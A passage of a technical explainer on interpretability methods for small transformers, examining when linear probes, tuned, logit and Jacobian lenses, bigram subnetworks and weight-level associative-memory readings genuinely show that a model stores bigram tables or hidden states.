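The swaps are weaker evidence of discrete states than they look. K-means groups nearby vectors, which tend to produce similar outputs, so almost any division into compact groups would show some difference. The untrained controls cover the belief probes and the transition tables but not the swaps. Forcing is a more specific test because it compares the output with an exact target. However, an average of many vectors may be unlike any vector the model normally produces, and even with the right average, the easy models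 remained 0.323 nats from the target.

The medium level therefore has the best evidence that training created something like the hidden states, because it is the only level where the trained vectors gave better transition tables than untrained ones and forcing also worked. The advantage over untrained vectors is modest, about 0.05 nats, and comes from five seeds. X added the untrained transition control after seeing the main results. A second transition matrix gave the same decline from easy to hard, but the reported comparisons for it use shuffled and random states, so they don't confirm the advantage over untrained networks.

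The experiment's small scale also limits the result. The clustering algorithm was given the number of states, four, and X used the true states to match groups to them. Neither would be possible with ordinary text. He examined one vector in the residual stream of a two-layer model and forced states at a single position. A larger model might carry beliefs at a layer with no counterpart in his model, or depend on evidence from much further back than four tokens. If it depended on such distant evidence, the token-history baseline would be much weaker and a successful belief probe more informative.

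## Why a linear probe can recover bigrams the model never learned

The stored bigram distribution depends only on the current token, so a probe on random embeddings can learn it from its training labels. If the vocabulary is small enough, the probe is guaranteed to be able to learn the whole bigram table.

### Building the probe by hand

Take the raw embeddings $w_E(i)$ without position vectors, and suppose for now that they have length one and are at right angles to each other. Let $u_j$ be the probe's output direction for next token $j$, with a 1 in entry $j$ and 0 elsewhere. Then set

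$$W_{\text{probe}} = \sum_i \sum_j \log \pi_b(j \mid i)\; u_j\, w_E(i)^\top .$$

Multiplying this matrix by $w_E(a)$ removes every term except those with $i = a$, because the other embeddings are orthogonal to $w_E(a)$. This leaves the list of log-probabilities for the token after $a$. We can fill in the whole table for the running example by letting the other tokens follow the pattern of chain 1, where the most likely move is always two places on.

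| Next token | After a | After b | After c | After d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −2.30 | −1.61 | −0.51 | −2.30 |
| b | −2.30 | −2.30 | −1.61 | −0.51 |
| c | −0.51 | −2.30 | −2.30 | −1.61 |
| d | −1.61 | −0.51 | −2.30 | −2.30 |

Applying softmax to the column for *a* gives back 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. The probe itself contains all 16 numbers. A researcher could fit the same probe to the same embeddings with labels from chain 2, where *b* follows *a* 60 percent of the time. The probe would reproduce chain 2's table just as exactly, even if the model had never seen a sequence from that chain.

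Real embeddings are rarely at right angles to each other. Suppose $w_E(a) = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $w_E(b) = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$, with the embeddings of c and d at right angles to both and to each other. The formula then adds 0.6 times the column for b to the column for a, and the probabilities of c and d after a become 0.42 and 0.41. Replacing each $w_E(i)^\top$ in the formula with $\tilde w_i^\top$ corrects this, where $\tilde w_i$ has a dot product of 1 with its own embedding and 0 with all the others. Here $\tilde w_a = (1, -0.75, 0, 0)$ and $\tilde w_b = (0, 1.25, 0, 0)$, and the formula gives the exact probabilities again. Such vectors exist whenever the embeddings are linearly independent, the condition Zhang and McCoy also need to read out the filler in a single role.

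Ordinary fitting produces this solution. Bietti and colleagues use the same formula, with the unembedding's directions in place of $u_j$, for the feed-forward matrix that stores bigrams in their model. With frozen embeddings, gradient descent can get close to the best such matrix, whose predicted probabilities match the true ones. Training a probe on the embedding is essentially the same problem, so the same argument explains how a probe stores bigrams.

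### When the tokens outnumber the dimensions

Linear independence requires at least as many dimensions as tokens, a condition that 65 characters in 128 dimensions easily meet. (A bias term makes room for one more token than there are dimensions.)

When there are more tokens than embedding dimensions, the table of scores $W_{\text{probe}} W_E$ has rank at most $d$, whatever the probe's weights. Adding a constant to all the scores for one current token doesn't change the softmax output, which allows one extra rank. A probe without a bias can therefore reproduce the log-probability table exactly only if that table has rank at most $d + 1$. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) derived this limit for the output layers of language models. The condition is stricter for a probe because its embeddings are fixed, while a language model can learn both the vectors and the output matrix.

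Even with the rank limit, a linear probe can come close to recovering bigrams the model never learned. If the four tokens are placed in two dimensions, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the best linear probe gives 0.06, 0.14, 0.56 and 0.24 after a, instead of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. That is a KL divergence of 0.022 nats, and the probe's top answer is right for all four tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) similarly argues that two dimensions are enough for a language model to get the most likely next token right and match its probability to any precision. A researcher who scores a probe by accuracy may therefore not notice the rank limit.

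### Position vectors and copied tokens

The residual stream also contains position vectors and attention outputs. Call this added material $r$. If the token embeddings are linearly independent and no combination of them (other than zero) lies in the space that $r$ can occupy, each $\tilde w_i$ can also have a product of zero with everything in that space. Then

$$W_{\text{probe}}\big(w_E(i) + r\big) = W_{\text{probe}}\, w_E(i),$$

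and the probe recovers the table as before. Four tokens and five positions need only nine directions. If the researcher records just one position, the position vector is constant and the bias term can cancel it.

The 65 token vectors and 256 position vectors can't all be linearly independent in 128 dimensions, so the recovery is only approximate. Bietti and colleagues analyze a simple version of this problem, in which a linear map must identify a token from the sum of its embedding and a random position vector. The gradient depends only on average inputs, and the average position is the same for every token, so a single idealized gradient step gives a nearly perfect classifier if the dimension is large enough. Once a linear map can identify the token, multiplying its output by the table of log-probabilities gives the bigram scores.

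The same applies to any attention output that carries a copy of the current token, such as the twice-copied a in the second attention output at position 5. If the copying keeps the token vectors independent, a probe on this output can give c its stored probability of 0.6, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the attention layer stores bigrams. The copy's strength may vary between sequences. At half the strength the probe was fitted to, the log-probabilities are halved and the probe's probabilities become 0.17, 0.17, 0.42 and 0.24, which are badly calibrated but give the same top answer.

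In large models, the problem extends beyond the embedding. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted linear probes for the input token at each layer. The probes did very well in the earliest layers and worse around the middle, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. A bigram probe is therefore least trustworthy in the early layers, where there is also the best reason to look for bigrams.

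### Bigram subnetworks

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for bigrams in trained models without fitting a new output layer. They kept a subset of a model's weights, set the rest to zero, and tested whether the remaining weights would predict each next token from the current token alone. They used eight models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families, with 70 million to about 1 billion parameters.

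To choose the subset, they gave every weight in the attention and feed-forward layers an adjustable number $m$, which a sigmoid function turned into a multiplier between 0 and 1. The original weights stayed frozen. Training adjusted the multipliers to minimize

$$\text{cross-entropy}\big(P_{\text{bigram}},\, \text{masked model}\big) + \lambda\, \frac{\lVert M \rVert_1}{|M|},$$

where $M$ is the set of multipliers and $\lambda$ is the penalty for keeping more weights. The sigmoid gradually became steeper and pushed each multiplier toward 0 or 1, so that at the end every weight was either in or out. This usually took 5,000 to 10,000 steps. The embeddings, the unembedding and the normalization parameters were always kept.

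Chang and Bergen scored each subnetwork by the correlation between its surprisals (the negative log-probabilities of the actual next tokens) and those of a bigram model. The best subnetwork in every model had a correlation above 0.95, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. Correlations stopped improving at roughly 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of only about 1.4 million weights, or 0.17 percent of those outside the embeddings, reached 0.959.

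The first feed-forward layer held more of these weights than any other layer. In Pythia 1B at the end of training, 82 percent of the subnetwork was in feed-forward layers and 18 percent in attention layers. The subnetworks persisted after the full model had begun making better predictions. In Pythia 1B, they were at their best more than 2,000 training steps after the full model's predictions had most resembled bigrams. Later they became less compact. A subnetwork of 500,000 weights could reach an estimated 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at step 143,000.

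Chang and Bergen studied the first layer's effect by fitting linear maps from each layer's vectors to the input embeddings and to the final vectors, and measuring how much rotation each map needed. In GPT-2 large, the first layer raised the median rotation to the input embeddings from 0 to 56 degrees and lowered the rotation to the final vectors from 71 to 46 degrees. The bigram subnetworks reproduced this shift much better than random subnetworks of the same size.

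When Chang and Bergen set the bigram subnetwork to zero, the models produced incoherent text that repeated one common token. Removing a random subnetwork of the same size and layout had almost no effect. Removing the bigram subnetwork raised the loss about as much as removing an "optimal" subnetwork, which they had trained to imitate the full model with as few weights as possible. In Pythia 1B, the bigram and optimal subnetworks overlapped 15 times as much as chance would predict.

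The damage alone doesn't show that these weights store bigrams, because weights that convert input vectors into a form later layers can use would also be essential. The optimal subnetworks are better evidence, because the sparsest ones predicted more like a bigram model than like the full model they were trained to imitate, even though their training never used bigram labels.

#### How much the embeddings explain

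The mask is a kind of probe, since choosing which of 805 million weights to keep stores information. Chang and Bergen tested this by searching for subnetworks in models with random weights. They also tried connecting the embeddings directly to the unembedding, and then connecting them through a fitted linear map. The table gives the correlations with bigram surprisals. Its subnetworks were found without a size penalty.

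| What makes the prediction | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trained model | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| Subnetwork of the trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Subnetwork of a random model | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Subnetwork of random layers, trained embeddings and unembedding | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Trained embeddings and unembedding alone | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
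| The same with a fitted linear map between them | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

Random layers contained subnetworks almost as good as those in trained layers when the embeddings and unembeddings were trained. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that training stored bigrams in the layers. The location of the subnetworks' weights isn't strong evidence either, because they were concentrated in the first feed-forward layer even in a randomly initialized model.

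The last row is the large-model version of the derivation above. These models have about 50,000 tokens and at most 2,048 dimensions, so success is no longer guaranteed. The map in GPT-2 small has about 590,000 entries, far too few to store an arbitrary table of 2.5 billion, so much of what it recovers must come from how training arranged the embeddings and the unembedding. Pythia 160M has vectors of the same length but scored only 0.615, which also suggests that the arrangement matters. The fitted map may therefore reveal bigram knowledge that training produced, but it doesn't show that the model had turned that knowledge into a prediction at the probed layer.

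### The tuned lens

Chang and Bergen draw a warning from this about the tuned lens, a popular method for reading predictions from the middle of a model. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, define it for layer $\ell$ as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big),$$

where norm is the model's final normalization. Fitting adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible in KL divergence. The older logit lens skips the fitting and sets $A_\ell$ to the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ to zero.

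Belrose and colleagues argue that using the model's own output as the label gives the lens no incentive to learn more than the model knows. That is a real advantage over true labels, but it doesn't stop the lens from doing the work of later layers. If a vector identifies only the current token $i$, the best possible lens returns the average of the model's final predictions after that token:

$$q(\cdot \mid i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid \text{context}) \;\big|\; \text{current token} = i\,\big].$$

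A hypothetical model can always work out the next token from context. After `a`, it predicts `a` with certainty in 10 percent of sequences, `b` in 10 percent, `c` in 60 percent and `d` in 20 percent. It never outputs this bigram distribution, but an ideal tuned lens on the embedding of `a` would give exactly 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2.

This matters for *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), which used the tuned lens to argue that early layers of large models produce statistical guesses that later layers refine. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for the final output. The logit lens instead gave mostly rare tokens in early layers, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its failure to decode those layers.

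Gupta and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens simply favors common tokens. Its average probability for each token matched the model's final average, and "the" remained a very frequent answer at early layers even after they cut its weight in the lens's training by a factor of 1,000. These checks make a simple frequency bias less likely, but the averages would match for any lens that learned the formula above, including one that read only the current token. They also argue that an artifact of the lens would appear at every layer, but this one would fade with depth because later vectors contain more context. Fitting the lens to the raw embeddings would test more directly whether the first layer adds anything.

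### Using the model's own unembedding

A fixed readout such as the logit lens can't learn the bigram table from labels, so any table it recovers must come from the model. In the running example, applying the unembedding $W_U$ to the feed-forward output $f^2_5$ gives the stored probabilities after the token a. If the embeddings and the unembedding directions are unrelated, applying $W_U$ to the embedding of a does not recover these probabilities.

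However, a fixed readout misses information in other coordinates. In Chang and Bergen's table, the unembedding alone had a correlation of 0.628 and the fitted map 0.936, with identical embeddings from Pythia 1B. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top answer was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. Chang and Bergen conclude that the logit lens is too weak for finding intermediate predictions and that the tuned lens may be too strong.

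The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is a compromise. It also applies a linear map before the unembedding, but it calculates the map from the model's own derivatives instead of fitting it to a target:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position $t$, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onward. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports its developers' main objection to the tuned lens, that training rewards correlation with the final output. On prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer.

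The Jacobian lens can still mislead a researcher looking for stored bigrams. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, where bigram subnetworks are concentrated. It also includes the average effect of later layers. In a model with a linear feed-forward layer $W_F$, ignoring attention, the lens at the embedding is $J = I + W_F$. Applied to the embedding of a, it would return the table stored in $W_F$, so the researcher would correctly conclude that the model stores the table but wrongly locate it in the embedding.

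### Withholding some tokens from fitting

Another remedy is to fit the probe on some current tokens and test it on others. A probe that memorizes one column of the table per token has learned nothing about a token it wasn't fitted on. But if the vector already contains next-token scores, a probe fitted on tokens a, b and c can learn a rule for reading them that also works on d.

A memorizing probe may score above chance on this test. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to a control task with random labels is a lookup table that guesses the most frequent label for unseen words. For bigrams, the equivalent guess is the average next-token distribution, so the probe's score on withheld tokens should be compared with the score of that guess. The choice of withheld tokens also matters because, according to *Measuring Memorization Effect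 in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020), words absent from the fitting data tend to be rare and unrepresentative of the language. With a small vocabulary, the researcher can avoid this problem by withholding each group of tokens in turn.

The same kind of memorization can affect labels that depend on several tokens. In an arithmetic task in *Reason to Rote* (2025), a linear probe could reach 50 percent validation accuracy just by memorizing which answer digit goes with which pair of input digits, so the study also used the logit lens. In its other task, no mapping from input to answer appeared in both the fitting and validation data, so a probe could not raise its validation accuracy by memorizing mappings.

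A small vocabulary makes a probe's failure hard to interpret. Suppose the recorded vector is exactly the four log-probabilities, and a least-squares probe without a bias is trained to copy them using a, b and c as examples. Three examples don't determine a linear map in four dimensions. The solution with the smallest weights gives b a probability of 0.19 after d instead of the correct 0.6, even though the vector for d already contains the right answer. With 65 characters the problem is milder if many of them have similar successors, but it doesn't disappear.

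A probe's success can also mislead when the model has trained embeddings. If "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" have similar embeddings and similar successors, a probe fitted on one will do well on the other even if later layers contribute nothing. The frozen random embeddings used by Bietti and colleagues rule this out because a withheld token's vector has no systematic relation to the others.

Fitting the probe on less data is a less strict version of the test. Hewitt and Liang found that training on fewer sentences made part-of-speech probes more selective, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words.

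### Comparing with the embedding

With a small vocabulary, a probe on the raw embeddings already scores perfectly, so this baseline is of limited use for detecting stored bigrams. A probe on the feed-forward output can't score higher, even if that layer stores the whole bigram table. If the two probes tie, the second probe's success isn't evidence that the layer learned the bigrams, though it may have.

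When tokens far outnumber dimensions, a linear map fitted to the embeddings leaves more room for improvement. In Pythia 160M, it reached only 0.615. A map fitted to a later vector could do much better, but part of the gain might come from a layer that makes tokens easier for a linear map to tell apart. Testing an untrained version of the layer helps rule that out. In a two-layer model, it is simpler to run each token's embedding through the feed-forward weights and the model's own unembedding, without fitting anything, and compare the result with the true bigram table.

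## Reading stored bigrams from the weights

A researcher has to know how a matrix stores a bigram table to read the table from it without fitting anything. Bietti and colleagues treat each weight matrix as an associative memory that pairs input vectors with output vectors. Multiplying the matrix by an input vector returns the output vectors paired with it. A researcher can use this account to predict which pairs each matrix in a small transformer should contain, then check them one at a time.

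### Weight matrices as associative memories

The outer product $v u^\top$ is a matrix. If $u$ has length one, the matrix turns $u$ into $v$, and it turns any vector at right angles to $u$ into zero. An associative memory is a weighted sum of such products:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top .$$

The number $v_j^\top W u_i$ measures how strongly $W$ links input $i$ to output $j$. If the input vectors are orthonormal and the output vectors are too, it equals $\alpha_{ij}$. The hand-built bigram probe in the previous section was a matrix of this kind.

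Random vectors come close to this ideal. If every entry is an independent Gaussian with variance $1/d$, each vector has length near one, and two different vectors overlap only slightly (by around 0.09 in 128 dimensions). These small overlaps add noise to each lookup. For a matrix that links 65 inputs to 65 outputs one to one, the correct output scores about 1 and the wrong ones typically score within 0.14 of zero, so the correct output nearly always scores highest.

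A random matrix is also useful because it turns a vector into one of about the same length that is nearly at right angles to the original. This lets a copied *a* share the residual stream with a current *a* without the two being confused.

With random vectors, a matrix can store more pairs than it has dimensions, as *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) notes in its review of this theory. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, study a one-layer model that must find one informative token in a sequence and return its partner. Without a feed-forward layer, the model needs $d^2$ to be at least roughly the size of the vocabulary. That condition is only for getting the top answer right, so the rank limit on exact probabilities still applies. A model with a smaller $d$ also needs more training sequences to learn the pairs, so a low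 score in a narrow model may reflect too little training rather than too little capacity.

Gradient descent builds these sums by itself. For a matrix $W$ between a fixed embedding and a fixed unembedding, each step adds a multiple of

$$\sum_{i,j} P(i)\,\big(\pi_b(j \mid i) - \hat p(j \mid i)\big)\, w_U(j)\, w_E(i)^\top ,$$

where $P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$ and $\hat p$ is the model's current prediction. Suppose the model starts by giving each of the four tokens a probability of 0.25. For the token a, the first step strengthens the link to c in proportion to $0.6 - 0.25 = 0.35$. It weakens the links to a and b in proportion to 0.15 each, and the link to d in proportion to 0.05. The updates stop when the predictions match the table.

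### Four target matrices

Bietti and colleagues wrote down one ideal matrix for each of four jobs in the two-layer model. Three of the matrices together form the copying mechanism, and the fourth holds the stored bigrams.

| Matrix | Target | What it links |
|---|---|---|
| $W^1_{QK}$ | $\sum_{t \ge 2} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top$ | each position to the one before it |
| $W^2_{QK}$ | $\sum_k w_E(k)\,(W^1_V w_E(k))^\top$ | the current token to a copy of the same token |
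| $W_{\text{out}}$ | $\sum_k w_U(k)\,(W_{\text{val}} w_E(k))^\top$ | a retrieved token to its own score |
| $W_F$ | $\sum_i \sum_j \log \pi_b(j \mid i)\, w_U(j)\, w_E(i)^\top$ | the current token to its stored next-token scores |

The sum for $W^2_{QK}$ covers every possible trigger token. If the triggers are the same in all sequences, the ideal $W_F$ can omit them, since attention alone is enough to process them. Multiplying either attention matrix by a large number sharpens the attention without changing which pair scores highest.

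### The recall score and the KL score

The recall score is the share of pairs for which the trained matrix $\hat W$ ranks the right output first:

$$R(\hat W) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ \arg\max_{j'}\, v_{j'}^\top \hat W u_i = j \Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of pairs in the target. For the output matrix, the input for b is $W_{\text{val}} w_E(b)$. If the scores for a, b, c and d come out as 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, the lookup counts as correct. Scores of 0.30, 0.31, 0.20 and 0.25 would count just the same, so the recall score measures ranking and ignores the margin. This is the "recall probe" mentioned earlier.

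A bigram table needs more than a correct top answer. Bietti and colleagues therefore compare the distribution that $W_F$ alone produces with the true one, averaged over the $N$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U W_F\, w_E(i)\big)\,\Big\|\,\pi_b(\cdot \mid i)\Big).$$

Take the ideal $W_F$ for the running example, and let the embeddings of a and b have an inner product of 0.09, with no other overlaps. Looking up a then returns the column of log-probabilities for a plus 0.09 times the column for b. The score of c is

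$$-0.511 + 0.09 \times (-2.303) = -0.718 .$$

The same calculation gives scores of −2.447, −2.510 and −1.655 for a, b and d. Softmax turns the four scores into probabilities of 0.10 for a, 0.10 for b, 0.58 for c and 0.23 for d. The true values are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, so this lookup contributes a KL divergence of only 0.002 nats.

The score puts the model's distribution first, and softmax never outputs exactly zero, so any zero in the true table makes the score infinite. Adding a small count to every pair avoids this, as does putting the true distribution first.

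### The order in which the matrices learn

Bietti and colleagues introduced these scores in 2023 to track a model during training. In their simplified two-layer transformer, they froze the embeddings, position vectors, unembedding, the first head's value and output matrices, and the second head's value matrix at their random starting values. They trained only the four matrices in the table, including $W_F$, a single linear layer after the second attention layer.

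Their first experiments isolated the copying mechanism. They removed $W_F$ and trained the model to predict only the tokens that follow a trigger's second and later occurrences. Each sequence had five random triggers. A model with a working induction head can predict these tokens perfectly. In each run, they froze some of the matrices at their initial values until iteration 300, then began training them.

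The output matrix had to learn first, since training the attention matrices achieved nothing while it was frozen. When trained alone, the output matrix learned the right links even though both heads still spread their attention almost evenly. The model's accuracy remained poor until the attention matrices were trained too, when it became nearly perfect. The second attention matrix learned more easily with the first frozen than the first did with the second frozen, though training both together seemed to help.

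It may seem odd that the output matrix can learn before attention works. With even attention, its input at the end of "a b c d a" is an average in which b, c and d have equal shares, so nothing in that input identifies b as the answer. But whenever the answer is b, b must be somewhere in the sequence, while other tokens appear only as often as usual. If all answers are equally common, one gradient step from zero produces

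$$W_{\text{out}} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_k w_U(k)\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^\top ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu_k$ is the average input when the answer is $k$, and $\bar\mu$ is the overall average. The difference $\mu_b - \bar\mu$ points mainly toward b. Bietti and colleagues found that a classifier based on these averages already picked up the signal after tens of thousands of tokens, and did better with larger $d$.

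The same step also links the twice-copied version of each token to that token's score, because the first head spreads its attention evenly and so mixes those copies into the average. Bietti and colleagues suggest that later training may remove these unwanted links.

Once the output matrix works, paying more attention to the right token improves the prediction, so the second attention matrix can start to learn. The first head still averages over all earlier tokens. In the example, the copy of a makes up all of the average at position 1, half at position 2 and a third at position 3. The second head therefore attends to many positions after the trigger first appears, and the model tends to predict the trigger itself. Only a previous-token head can make position 2 stand out, so changing the first attention matrix now improves the prediction. Bietti and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting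 with one trigger and uniform probabilities, three gradient steps in this order are enough to build the mechanism.

The first attention matrix learned the links for the first 64 positions much faster than those for later positions. The mechanism needs only one earlier occurrence of the trigger, and the first usually comes early in the sequence. A recall score averaged over all 256 positions would therefore understate how well a previous-token head performs at the early positions, which matter most.

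### Bigrams first, then the induction head

When Bietti and colleagues trained all four matrices on every token, the model learned the bigrams first. The loss on ordinary tokens and the KL score of $W_F$ fell quickly. The recall score of the output matrix also rose early, but predictions after triggers improved only mildly until the model had learned the attention matrices. The current token's embedding is a strong and simple signal from the start, while the attention outputs are at first mostly noise.

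The scores also helped explain why some data slowed the copying mechanism. With few triggers, or only rare fixed ones, the delay seemed to come from the output matrix, which saw fewer examples. Random triggers seemed to slow the attention matrices instead, because $W^2_{QK}$ had more tokens to store. The comparison isn't quite fair to random triggers, since with fixed triggers the $W^2_{QK}$ score covered only those triggers. The output matrix and $W^2_{QK}$ both had better recall with uniform outputs than with outputs drawn from the bigram table. The first attention matrix did about equally well with either.

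Comparing all the values of $v_j^\top \hat W u_i$, not just the largest, showed differences that recall does not capture. The intended links were the strongest overall, but they were weaker for late positions in $W^1_{QK}$ and for some triggers in $W^2_{QK}$. The weaker triggers included capital letters, which are rare in the text and so seldom served as triggers. The links in the output matrix were about equally strong, as expected when outputs are drawn uniformly.

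Bietti and colleagues trained a version with a nonlinear feed-forward layer, layer normalization and trainable embeddings, and its recall scores followed a similar course, so the results did not depend entirely on the frozen parts. A version with four heads per layer was harder to interpret. One head in the first layer did most of the previous-token copying, but the induction behavior was spread across several heads in the second layer. The head that performs a given function can also change between training runs, so a low recall score for one head may only mean that another head performs that function.

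### When the scores drift from their targets

Late in training, the scores of $W_F$ and the output matrix became slightly worse, even though the model had learned the task. Bietti and colleagues suspect that $W_F$ had begun to use the induction head's output to detect triggers. If so, the assumed target was no longer the best matrix for $W_F$.

The original table was also a slightly wrong target because random triggers change the next-token frequencies in the training data. In the earlier example, where a acts as a trigger at 20 percent of its occurrences, the best prediction from a alone is 0.13, 0.13, 0.53 and 0.21. A layer that learned exactly these values would still be 0.013 nats from the original table. The effect is largest for the most common characters, which serve as triggers most often.

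When the target is chosen in advance, a positive result is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one. If the trained matrix reproduces the bigram table, it must contain that table, because computing the score involves no fitting. If the score gets worse, the model may have lost the bigrams, stored them elsewhere, or come to use the matrix for something more useful. If the KL score rises while the model's loss on ordinary tokens stays flat or falls, the model is unlikely to have lost the bigrams.

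If the embeddings are trainable, the model could store associations there rather than in the feed-forward weights. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts that link each subject to one attribute per relation, much as a person has one birthplace and one occupation. The trained embedding of each subject was approximately a sum of vectors for its attributes, and the feed-forward layer selected the attribute for the queried relation. This differs from the outer-product account, which would place the facts in the feed-forward weights.

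To test this, they froze the feed-forward layer and gave the subjects suitable new embeddings for a new set of facts. The model answered correctly without retraining, so the layer could not have been storing the original facts. Bietti and colleagues use random, frozen embeddings, so their model can't store bigrams in the embeddings. That makes $W_F$ easy to read, but it also means their experiments can't show where an ordinary model would store its bigrams.

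### Multiplying out the direct path

A bigram resembles a fact with only one relation, "is followed by". If the embeddings can change, the vector for a could simply include a part that raises the score of c, and the model would need no layer to look it up. The product

$$W_U W_E ,$$

where the columns of $W_E$ are the token embeddings, shows whether this has happened. It is a table with one score for each pair of current and next tokens. Elhage and colleagues call this route the direct path.

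In a deeper model, the direct path only has to supply what the other components don't. With a linear feed-forward layer, the stored scores for the current token are, leaving out attention,

$$W_U (I + W_F) W_E = W_U W_E + W_U W_F W_E .$$

Suppose each term holds half of every log-probability in the running example. Either term alone would give probabilities of 0.17, 0.17, 0.42 and 0.24 after *a*, and a researcher could conclude that the model had learned a blurred version of the bigrams. Only the sum gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. In the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues, the direct path consists of random overlaps of around 0.09, so measuring $W_F$ alone introduces little error.

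Attention also adds to the sum, because a head that attends to its own position turns the current token into next-token scores. So a weak direct path shows only that this path doesn't contain the whole bigram table, and the model may still store the rest elsewhere.

### Finding training chains in single neurons

A model trained on several Markov chains has several transition tables to store. Park and colleagues looked for these tables in the feed-forward layer of the second block, where each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. They passed each vector through the final normalization, the unembedding and softmax, which gave one next-token distribution per neuron. Then, for each row of a training chain's transition table, they chose the neuron whose distribution was closest to that row in KL divergence.

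Choosing the best of 256 neurons would produce a fairly close match for almost any row. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the search with a randomly initialized model and with chains the trained model had never seen. The table gives the average KL divergence over 100 rows.

| Training chains | Rows from training chains | Rows from unseen chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
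| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The random model scored 0.34, and all the trained models beat it easily, even on unseen chains. With four chains, the match was about twice as close for chains from training as for unseen ones, which is good evidence that single neurons had stored rows of the training chains' tables. With 64 chains the advantage was small, and with 2,048 it almost disappeared.

The number of rows helps explain this. Four chains with ten states have 40 rows, so a model could dedicate several neurons to each row. Sixty-four chains have 640 rows, more than twice the number of neurons. A model could still store them by combining neurons, and Park and colleagues found signs of this. When they added up the outputs of the most active neurons, weighted by activity, they needed more neurons to approximate the right row as the number of chains grew. A poor match with single neurons is therefore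 weak evidence that a model has not memorized its chains.

The timing fits the behavioral results better. With four chains, the neurons' advantage for training rows over random ones grew when the model's predictions began to resemble 2-Mem, the predictor that identifies the chain and uses that chain's stored table. With 2,048 chains, where the model instead counted pairs within the sequence, the neurons showed no such advantage.

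Because the normalization step removes the length of each neuron's vector, a neuron that hardly affects the output can yield as sharp a distribution as one that dominates it. The method finds rows that a neuron could contribute, but a researcher still has to check that the neuron is active when that row is needed.

### What the weights contain early in training

The targets so far come from reasoning about how a model could solve an artificial task. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, instead derive the early weights from the statistics of the training text. They argue that partly frozen models like the one above are too far from ordinary training, so they train all the weights of an attention-only transformer at once. But they simplify the model by giving each token its own coordinate instead of an embedding, so each weight matrix is already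 a table of token pairs.

Three mappings describe the early weights:

- The **bigram mapping** $\bar B$ has the entries $\bar B_{ij} = P(i)\big(P(j \mid i) - 1/N\big)$, which are high when $j$ often follows $i$.
- The **interchangeability mapping** $\bar B^\top \bar B$ links tokens that tend to follow the same tokens, such as "happy" and "sad".
- The **context mapping** $\bar\Phi$ links a token to those that often appear anywhere before it, such as "fish" to "pond".

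Starting from small random weights, after $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix is close to $s\eta \bar B$. The value matrices are close to a multiple of $\bar\Phi^\top \bar B^\top$, and the attention matrices are close to a more complicated combination of all three mappings. These approximations are the same for every layer. The value matrices grow with the square of the learning rate and the attention matrices with its fourth power, so the output matrix changes first. In experiments by Bietti and colleagues, the attention matrices also changed after the output matrix.

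In the four-token example, the first gradient step produced exactly the bigram mapping, which is not yet a table of log-probabilities. If all four tokens are equally common, the row for a is −0.04, −0.04, 0.09 and −0.01. Used as scores, these numbers rank c first but give it a probability of only 0.27. Checking the top-ranked token would therefore find the bigrams at this stage, but a researcher who relied on the KL score alone would miss them, because it would be 0.26 nats, barely better than the 0.30 of a uniform guess.

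Im and colleagues tested the theory on a three-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They measured the cosine similarity between the actual weights and the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction. With a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for 100 epochs. With a rate of 0.05, it was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35 nats. For a three-layer model with sequences of 200 tokens, the proof guarantees the approximation for only about five steps at the smaller rate and for none at the larger one, so most of the support for the theory comes from the experiments.

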